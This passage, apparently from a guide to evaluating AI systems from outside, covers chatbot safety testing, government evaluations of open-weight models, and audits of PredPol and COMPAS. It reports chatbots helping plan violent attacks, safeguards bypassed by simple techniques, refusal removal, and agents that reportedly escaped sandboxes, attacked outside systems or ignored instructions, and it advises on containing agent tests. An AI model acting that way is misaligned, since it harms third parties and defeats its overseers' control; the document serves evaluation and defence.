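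These are percentages of responses, not scenarios. They are consistent with 72 scored responses per chatbot, or four per scenario, since 70 out of 72 is 97% and 55 out of 72 is 76%. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval for Claude's 76% would be about 65% to 86%. But responses within a scenario have a lot in common, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Even so, this design can support some comparisons that GAO's cannot, because every chatbot received the same scenarios. Perplexity always assisted and Claude mostly refused, a difference far too large to be chance. Perplexity and Meta AI differed by only about two responses, which means very little.

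The most widely repeated finding, that eight of the ten chatbots would help, depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They counted a chatbot among the eight if it assisted in more than half of its responses. This would include a chatbot that assisted 51% of the time but not one that assisted 49% of the time, though users could hardly tell them apart, so the percentages are more informative than the count.

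A 97% assistance rate in a test like CCDH and CNN's also doesn't mean that 97% of the answers would have been much use to an attacker. One example of assistance was ChatGPT giving campus maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence. Such a map may be easy to find and is harmless in most conversations, but ChatGPT was wrong to supply it after the user had given reasons for alarm. CCDH and CNN were measuring whether chatbots notice such reasons, whereas GAO's experts judged whether a plan would work.

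The researchers deliberately put warning signs in the prompts, in the form of racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and language from incels, an online subculture hostile to women. These signs push the chatbot towards refusing, which makes its assistance harder to excuse, even if a critic could call the prompts leading. However, real attackers may hide their intentions, and the study doesn't measure how chatbots respond when they do. It also doesn't estimate how often teenagers receive such help, because very few send anything like these prompts.

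The study used a teenage persona to compare products that accept teenagers with at least one that doesn't. Anthropic required Claude users to be at least 18, so no 13-year-old could honestly have opened an account. This makes the study weaker evidence about protections for children, but it doesn't excuse any of the answers, since a chatbot shouldn't help an adult plan an attack either.

### Repeating a test after something changes

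Testers can also compare a chatbot before and after an update. Common Sense Media did this in 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for accounts of users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes how its staff tested ChatGPT in July and early August, before the launch on 18 August. After the launch, they confirmed that their accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts. The two rounds included more than 4,000 prompts in total.

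The results were mixed. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before the launch. But it got worse at some kinds of crisis support, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account by a member of the institute. When given prompts that clinical reviewers had said called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses before the launch and 23% afterwards. The rate at which it pointed users to a specific kind of health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%.

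The percentages in both drops are shares of the prompts the clinicians had picked out, not of all 4,000. With 100 of those prompts in each round, a fall from 33% to 23% could easily be chance, but with 500 it almost certainly wouldn't be.

The new teen features might not have caused the drop, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Running the same crisis prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped, because a similar drop there would suggest a change that affected all users.

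The institute also expected ChatGPT to respond properly at least 95% of the time on five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. A high threshold makes sense when a single bad answer could contribute to a suicide, but where to set it is a judgement about acceptable risk. The institute's rating was "Unacceptable Risk", and readers who would accept 90% could reach a different rating from the same results.

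The test of parental alerts shows why the type of account matters. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, in conversations lasting up to an hour. The parents' accounts received no alerts. The wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. Testers using only old accounts, or only new ones, would have missed this pattern.

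OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). After the tests, the company disclosed that activation can take several hours on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that alerts also failed well after that period. If most of the failures came in the first few hours, the test found that alerts can fail on a family's first day, which is worth knowing but is a much narrower problem than a general failure of alerts. The best way to settle this would be to publish, for each account, the time between linking it to a parent and starting the conversation.

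In another test, the institute's staff registered as adults and then behaved like teenagers to see whether ChatGPT would identify them as teenagers. They sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning things like middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version. Because OpenAI's system classifies accounts, the sample size is the number of accounts tested, not the number of prompts. A one-week test would also make a system that needs two weeks of activity look broken. Still, a user who explicitly says they are 13 should be easy to identify.

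Common Sense Media takes money from companies it tests. The institute started with a budget of $20 million a year and backers including the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO, though the funders have no say in its research. The harsh rating suggests that OpenAI's money didn't buy leniency. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a reader might suspect that its money encouraged the harshness, which is a good reason to want the full records.

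CCDH also put its earlier questions to ChatGPT again after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of harmful responses rose from 43% to 53%, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme. This rise could be due to chance. If each version had answered 60 questions once, a gap of ten points or more would appear about a quarter of the time even if GPT-5 were no worse.

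Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own articles about them. Multiple models gave false information both times. Full Fact had already investigated the claims, so it knew which answers were wrong. Once its articles were online, errors by chatbots that could search the web were harder to excuse.

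These questions were about false claims that had fooled people, so they were probably harder than most of what users ask and can't provide a general error rate. Asking each question once in each round also isn't enough to tell learning from luck. A chatbot that answers a question wrongly half the time, at random, has a one in four chance of being wrong before the article and right after it, which would look like learning. Asking each question ten times in each round would largely solve this.

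### When the tester is a competitor

Competitors use the same methods. Meta contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). As described, this is very close to what CCDH and Common Sense Media did. If the accounts, prompts and scoring were sound, the results are as valid as any other tester's.

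Even a well-designed test by a competitor gives the public no assurance that it will see the unfavourable results. A company that runs 20 comparisons between two equally safe chatbots has about a 40% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result in its own favour. If it publishes only that result, the conclusion can be wrong even if every published number is correct.

The competitor also chooses what to test. It can leave out the harms its own chatbot handles badly, or write scoring rules that favor the refusals its own engineers trained. Meta AI's 97% in the CCDH and CNN study gives Meta an obvious reason to look for faults in other chatbots. Meta could also use the tests to find better safeguards and copy them, which would be good for teenagers, but parents who use the other chatbots wouldn't learn about the failures unless someone published them.

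A body with links to a developer can avoid some of these problems. In July 2026 the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, published a test of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the board wrote seven requests for political criticism, such as a pamphlet or a limerick, and put them to the models as a user based in Australia. The requests were about authorities in permissive countries, such as Japan and Britain, and in restrictive ones, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

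This method resembles paired tests of housing discrimination, because the request stays the same while the target changes. A model that refuses all political pamphlets would score the same for both groups of countries. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in the permissive countries. The board could not determine why, and seven requests are a small sample of political speech. But it did include Meta's models, when leaving them out would have been the easiest way to favour the company.

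A competitor that wants outsiders to believe its findings can go further by putting its own product through the same script, registering the prompts and scoring rules with an outside body before starting, and releasing every result. It can also pay an independent group to repeat the test from accounts the competitor doesn't control, under a contract that lets the group publish whatever it finds.

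## Testing models whose weights can be downloaded

Common Sense Media could not tell whether ChatGPT's weaker crisis support in August 2026 came from the new teen features or from a change to the underlying model. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model avoids that uncertainty, because the copy stays the same until the evaluator changes it. The best-documented tests of this kind come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that has evaluated a series of Chinese models.

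### What a download gives the evaluator

An evaluator can rerun a test on the same weights years later, and a critic can download them to check the result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says one benefit of such models is that providers cannot change or retire a copy already in use.

An evaluator who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has no account that the developer can suspend, and can send as many automated prompts as the hardware allows. The model's licence may still impose conditions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

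When evaluators run a downloaded model on their own servers, the developer doesn't see the prompts, so it can't tailor answers to an auditor, and a held-out benchmark stays private. CAISI ran its unpublished programming test, PortBench, on Chinese models using servers it controlled. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with PortBench, it had to send the tasks through cloud services, whose operators could in principle keep them.

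The weights are free to download, but running the largest models requires expensive data-centre processors. A newsroom could rent access to the model from a hosting company, but would then have to trust the company to run the model unaltered.

### CAISI's evaluations and what it discloses about contact

CAISI has tested models with downloadable weights since at least 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as GovConExec's *NIST Review* reported. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. Its four evaluations from May to September 2026 covered three developers.

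| Model | Developer | Evaluation published | Weights public by then? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May | Yes | About eight months behind the leading American models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July | Yes | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July | No, due by 27 July | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, but well below the best American models |
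| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September | Yes | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not mention any contact with the developers, so there is no good basis for saying that any of these companies refused to cooperate. CAISI may never have asked them for anything, may have asked and received no answer, or may have had some help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment on GLM-5.2, but this does not show that Z.ai refused a request from CAISI.

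The Kimi K3 test is harder to classify. CAISI and AISI ran it jointly and published their results four days before the weights were due, so they probably did not use a public download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but does not describe the setup. They could have used Moonshot's API or another company's. If Moonshot gave them an early copy for testing, this was an invited evaluation.

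Because their access was limited, the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. They warned that this made the estimate less certain than those for other models. They also let Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network ten times. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all of them once. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were released.

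### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy most of it. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. Z.ai offered both a version that stores each number in 16 bits and a compressed version, FP8, that uses 8. Compression saves memory but can make a model less accurate. CAISI chose FP8 because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, suggested that Z.ai itself served that version to users.

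It used the settings Z.ai recommended, including the system prompt, the amount of reasoning and the randomness of the answers. For mathematics, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a tester who overlooked it would have understated the model's ability, and Z.ai could fairly have objected.

CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics test). This is a useful check on the setup, because scores usually come out lower than the developer's if the evaluator has cut off the model's reasoning too early or damaged the weights when compressing them. The match also suggests that the FP8 version was about as capable as the full one, at least on these questions.

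This check is limited. Both benchmarks ask self-contained questions, so matching scores might not reveal a fault in the software tools that a model uses over many steps in an agentic test. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, where models repair real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. CAISI had no developer results to reproduce on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, the areas that matter most for security, because Z.ai had published none. A match also does not show that a high score reflects real ability, since a model that saw the answers to a public benchmark in training will do well for both the developer and the evaluator.

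A model can get different scores on the same benchmark even when its weights haven't changed. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of 0.9 points either way. The Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, lists GLM-5.2 at 24%. The institutes don't explain the change. The weights were the same, so the difference must have come from how they ran or scored the test, or from chance. Using a saved copy rules out changes to the model, but evaluators still need to publish their settings.

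### Why Z.ai's own service may behave differently

CAISI did not query Z.ai's API or any other company's copy of GLM-5.2. It cautions that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Z.ai could add filters or switch to a newer version without announcing it. The choice of FP8 was also inferred from a listing. Statistical tests can help identify which model a host is running, but they need responses from the model it serves.

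So CAISI's findings apply to the downloaded model with the settings CAISI used. For some purposes, that is the better version to test. A criminal who wants to avoid being watched will probably also run a private copy, which won't have Z.ai's filters. But a parent or employer who wants to know how Z.ai's chatbot behaves needs tests of the chatbot itself.

Someone with a private copy can also remove its refusals, which evaluators call abliteration. CAISI did not test models altered this way, and says its results measure only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts. The results are therefore a lower limit on the danger. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

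### From test scores to odds

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ (theta), and each task has a difficulty, δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

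If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula also implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale.

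CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, a difference of 460. It equated every 200 points with a threefold increase in the odds, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's, which does not mean that it solves 12.5 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance on a task, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, or a chance of about 93%. Where DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 58%, and where DeepSeek V4 has 90%, GPT-5.5 should have about 99%. The same gap in ability therefore looks small on an easy benchmark.

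The ratio of 12.5 is approximate. CAISI gives each score a 28-point margin of error, so if the two errors are independent, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 16. CAISI's July reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. The threefold figure in May was probably rounded from the same scale.

A bigger problem is that the formula gives each model a single ability score for all subjects. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 4.4 times as high. On PUMaC, a mathematics competition, both scored 96%. On every benchmark where GPT-5.5 scored below 100%, the odds ratio calculated from the raw percentages is far below 12.5. This is partly because each benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither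 does, which narrows the gap in total scores. But DeepSeek V4 was also much closer to GPT-5.5 in some subjects than in others, so its overall score depends on which subjects CAISI included and how much weight it gave them.

### The dispute over the eight-month lag

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

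Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's own results, DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. It fell well behind on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek had not included any of these three benchmarks in its technical report. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark in the published results, counted as much as mathematics, with three.

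Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. A model that does well on public tests but poorly on held-out ones may have trained on the public questions. But DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench, a held-out benchmark, for mistakes, and nobody outside CAISI can repeat that part of the evaluation. The held-out tests don't account for the whole gap, since it also appears on CTF-Archive, which is public. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's CTF-Archive score from a subset of the challenges, though, so that score is weaker evidence than a full run.

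Critics can also point out that the US government was testing its rivals' models. In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, about a week before CAISI published, the White House accused foreign companies of copying American models through distillation and said the resulting products only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quoted the memorandum and argued that this claim was no longer consistently true, giving the hacking ability of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 as an example. CAISI's conclusion about DeepSeek V4 was convenient for the White House, which is a good reason to look closely at CAISI's methods but isn't evidence that it biased the test.

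CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it could not have run 30 benchmarks and published the nine that made DeepSeek look worst. A dated public copy of the suite would make this claim more convincing, but CAISI does not cite one. Even a suite chosen beforehand could have favoured American models, perhaps unintentionally. The suite has also changed since then. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no abstract reasoning benchmark and adds ExploitBench, so comparing the two reports does not establish that Chinese models caught up by two months between May and July.

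CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though its 2025 review had found DeepSeek more expensive. It also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

The best check is whether other evaluators get similar results. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found it comparable to a model released five months earlier. On the simulated company network, it did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the leaders even when it was released. AISI also agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI is, like CAISI, a government body,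 the two are allies, and these figures cover only cybersecurity. Still, the figures make a lag of several months credible, though whether it was five months or eight depends mostly on the tasks.

Results also depend on the budget each model is given. CAISI limited how much text each model could process per task. Dual Use, Lebovic's site, objected to such arbitrary limits because cost constrains most real users. AISI's figures support the objection. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 70 would succeed is about 76%. An equal limit on text is reasonable for comparing ability, but it can understate how useful a cheap model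 would be to someone who can keep trying.

### Different access to American and Chinese models

CAISI had access to the American models that the public lacks. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled. The joint Kimi K3 assessment did the same with American models. Ordinary customers can't disable these safeguards, so the developers presumably cooperated. That fits CAISI's role, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to work with leading American developers, according to NIST, its parent agency. A chart that compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 can therefore combine results from a publicly downloaded model with results that relied on special access.

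Disabling the filters makes sense for comparing what the models can do, but customers can't buy the versions tested. The results show that the strongest American models, without their filters, could do more damage than GLM-5.2, but not that a criminal with a normal subscription would get more help from them.

For the tests of safeguards, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on. It ran GLM-5.2 without adding any, as someone who downloaded it would. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. The comparison between an American product and a Chinese download is fair, but it is little help in judging which company protects its own customers better, because CAISI never tested the product Z.ai hosts.

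Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the contrast. If it ran GLM-5.3 without added filters, its comparison has the same limitation as CAISI's. But because Z.ai published the weights, anyone with enough computing power, including Z.ai, can check the claim about GLM-5.3. Outsiders can't check the claim about Claude as thoroughly, because they have only the public product.

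### Containing tests of agents

An evaluator who runs a downloaded model as an agent also takes over responsibility for what it does. The developer of a hosted model may notice an attack on somebody else's computer and close the account, but nobody except the evaluator is monitoring a private copy. AISI points out that monitoring and user bans depend on control over access, which a developer gives up when it releases the weights.

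By August 2026, independent security researchers had reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) grouped that report with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents left test environments and attacked outside systems. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Telling a model to stay inside the test environment is therefore not an adequate safeguard, and the environment has to contain the model even when it tries to leave.

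The simplest protection is to run the model on a network with no internet connection. If a task needs outside software, the evaluator can copy it in beforehand. The machines should hold no real passwords, personal data or keys to cloud accounts, because an agent that finds them may use them. Someone should test the barriers with a harmless program before the model runs, and the logs should go to a separate machine that the agent can't alter. A person also needs to watch the test and be able to stop it, since an agent left unattended overnight can do a lot of damage.

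Evaluators should also decide in advance what to do if containment fails. They need to know who can cut off the network, whom to warn and which records to preserve. The developer can't help much at that point, because it can't switch off a copy running on someone else's machines. NIST has recently published guidance on what to do when containment fails.

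## Using leaked records and reconstructed predictions

Outsiders can't open an account with some AI systems or download their weights. For example, police departments buy crime forecasts and courts buy risk scores, and the people affected never see the software. An evaluator can still study records of what such a system produced, or build a surrogate model that imitates it. Journalists and academics developed most of these methods before 2025, on systems much simpler than today's chatbots.

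### Crime forecasts on an unsecured server

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. Each prediction was a 500-by-500-foot box for officers to patrol during a particular shift. The company said its algorithm used no data on race and so could not violate civil rights as other predictive software might.

Gizmodo reporters found the predictions through a page on the Los Angeles police's public website that linked to PredPol's cloud storage, which had no password. The Markup (2021), which analysed the files with Gizmodo, describes two downloads, in June 2020 and January 2021, that captured 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. The reporters dropped foreign users, private security firms and any department with less than six months of data. That left 38 American police and sheriff's departments and more than 5.9 million predictions.

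They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% of block groups with those of the whole jurisdiction. In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the jurisdiction. The same was true of low-income households in at least 27 jurisdictions. In at least 28, White residents were over-represented in the least-targeted areas.

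The figure of 32 is less striking than it sounds. The Markup seems to have counted a jurisdiction if either Black or Latino residents were over-represented. If each group independently had an even chance of being over-represented, at least one would be in that position in 28 or 29 of the 38 jurisdictions by luck alone. The separate counts were lower, at 25 for Black residents and 21 for Latino residents, so the pattern for White residents is better evidence. Correlations between the number of predictions and residents' race were also weak in the typical jurisdiction. But block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, which may have hidden part of the pattern. When the reporters looked inside 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010, they found that predictions in 89 of them fell most heavily on blocks with more Black or Latino residents.

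PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts, which produced extra predictions, and that the files for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after a department stopped using the software. The reporters kept the Jacksonville predictions because the police there had received them. They had already removed predictions from outside the dates when each department used the software, which should have removed the zombie reports. MacDonald did not explain what data were missing. He also said that some areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. This claim would explain the disparity without disproving it, and the leaked files can't be used to test the claim because they contain predictions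 but no records of crimes.

The files are good evidence of where PredPol told these 38 departments to patrol, but not of what officers did. The reporters filed more than 100 public records requests to find out. Eleven departments supplied arrest data, which showed no strong link between predictions and arrests. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers apparently responded to fewer than 2% of the predictions, though the department's records may have been incomplete.

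Most of the departments that replied to the reporters had already stopped using PredPol, so the investigation did not cause them to stop. One was Elgin, Illinois, whose deputy police chief described the software's effect as "policing bias-by-proxy", according to Gizmodo's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases*. The Markup's follow-up, *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023), compared 23,631 of the Plainfield predictions with crimes later reported to the police and found that fewer than 100 matched. Geolitica was due to close at the end of that year.

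### Checking a leak

An evaluator first has to establish that leaked records are real. The PredPol reporters could trace the files from a police website to storage that the company controlled. They also sent PredPol their data and methods before publishing, and the company said the reports "appeared to be" its own. Someone who receives files from an anonymous source has no such trail, but they can look for details that a forger would be unlikely to know, or check an email's digital signature, which stops matching if anyone edits the message. They should check a random sample of the records, because a forger can mix invented records with real ones.

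To check whether leaked records are complete, an evaluator needs a list from another source to compare them with. Public contracts suggested that police in Lakewood, Washington, had used PredPol during the same period, but the storage held no data for them. The evaluator can also work out how much missing data would change the conclusion. The pattern appeared in 32 of 38 jurisdictions, so another 26 without it would bring the share down to half. PredPol could plausibly have had that many other customers, so the finding applies only to the 38 departments.

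Genuine records can still mislead if somebody selected them. An employee with a grievance could pass on the worst 1% of a system's outputs. Selection was less of a worry with PredPol because the company had accidentally left its storage open and the reporters took everything they found. When a person has chosen the files, the evaluator should ask how, and ideally get every record from dates that the evaluator picks. However, asking an insider to copy more files increases the evaluator's legal risk. An evaluator who can't get an unselected batch should treat the records only as examples and not calculate a rate from them.

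### Running PredPol's published algorithm

Five years before the PredPol investigation, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied the software in *To predict and serve?* without seeing any of its real predictions. PredPol had published its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal, so they ran it themselves on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For each day of 2011, the algorithm used earlier records to predict where drug crime would be highest.

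Lum and Isaac also estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Yet two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

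The researchers then simulated what would happen if police found more crime wherever they patrolled. They added 20% to the recorded crimes in each targeted place and fed the new totals back into the algorithm. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it was already targeting. But the 20% was an assumption. PredPol maintained that patrols deter crime, and if they deter enough of it, the feedback could instead lower the predictions for those places.

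This work showed that an algorithm with no data on race can reproduce a racial pattern in police records. It couldn't show that PredPol's customers were getting such predictions. The commercial product might have differed from the published algorithm, and PredPol said it advised customers not to use the software for drug offences. The leaked files later weakened PredPol's defence by showing that police in Piscataway, New Jersey, had received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

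PredPol's founders responded with their own research, which The Markup summarises. In Los Angeles, they found that people of colour were arrested at about the same overall rate whether software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This doesn't show whether the software was biased, since both methods could be. In 2018 a team led by one of the founders estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the disparity that made the predictions somewhat less accurate, but the company did not adopt it. MacDonald said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The Indianapolis estimate is probably the best support for Lum and Isaac, because it came from people with good reason to want a different result.

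### How COMPAS scores defendants

Evaluators can sometimes get a system's outputs lawfully, through public records requests. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, used one to obtain the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. In 2016 it reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong definition of fairness, and that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both definitions.

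ProPublica also argued that race was associated with higher scores even among defendants with similar ages and criminal histories. That claim required a regression, a statistical model used here to estimate the effect of race separately from other factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that ProPublica had misjudged how COMPAS treats age.

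Northpointe's documentation describes the scores as weighted sums. For the risk of violent reoffending, the formula is

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocation and education) + w₅(history of noncompliance).

The weights are secret, and the last three terms are subscales that Northpointe calculates from a long questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues worked around this by looking at people arrested for the first time. For them, age at first arrest equals current age, and the subscales should often be at their lowest. When they are, the score should depend only on age. On a graph of score against age, these people's scores should form the bottom edge of the data, which by Northpointe's formula should be a straight line with a slope of −(w₁ + w₂).

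The edge was curved, with the violence score falling by about 0.205 points a year up to the age of 22 but by only 0.025 a year after 48. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so a regression that underestimates how much COMPAS adds for youth can attribute part of the effect of age to race.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left of each score, with and without knowing the defendant's race. Including race hardly improved the predictions. In their best model of the general score, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after age and criminal history are taken into account.

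Rudin and colleagues raise a serious objection to how ProPublica's regression handled age, but it doesn't settle whether COMPAS scores depend on race. ProPublica's published results give separate effects for defendants under 25 and over 45, so its model didn't treat the effect of age as a single straight line, though it was cruder than the real curve. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use, which may be related to race. Adding race slightly improved their predictions in all eight comparisons they published, so a weak dependence on race fits their results better than none. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction.

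Rudin and colleagues' criticism of ProPublica's regression does not change the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants, because ProPublica counted those errors directly from real scores and arrests. But they also showed that a model using only age would be just as "unfair" by the same measure, which affects what the difference means. The Broward records are therefore strong evidence of who was harmed by the mistakes, but weak evidence of whether COMPAS treats two otherwise identical defendants differently because of race.

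In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's report, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS but required written warnings about its limits, including doubts about its treatment of minorities.

### How a surrogate can create a false gap

Rudin and colleagues also criticised other researchers who had tried to imitate COMPAS from incomplete data. A surrogate model that lacks an important input will rely on related inputs instead. If older defendants have steadier jobs and the surrogate has no employment data, it will exaggerate the effect of age. It may predict the scores accurately and still misrepresent the reasons for them.

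A surrogate can also be wrong about the size of a gap between groups even when it nearly always agrees with the real system. Suppose a system flags 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, so there is no gap. An evaluator builds a surrogate that adds some flags the system did not give and misses some that it did.

| | System flags | Surrogate adds | Surrogate misses | Surrogate flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
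| Group A (1,000 people) | 200 | 10 | 10 | 200 (20%) |
| Group B (1,000 people) | 200 | 60 | 10 | 250 (25%) |

The surrogate is wrong about 20 people in group A and 70 in group B, or 90 out of 2,000, so it agrees with the system on 95.5% of cases. But an evaluator who trusted it would report that the system flags group B five percentage points more often than group A, when it actually flags both groups at the same rate.

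The mistakes cancel out in group A and pile up in group B. In general, the false gap is

(added − missed) / size of group B − (added − missed) / size of group A.

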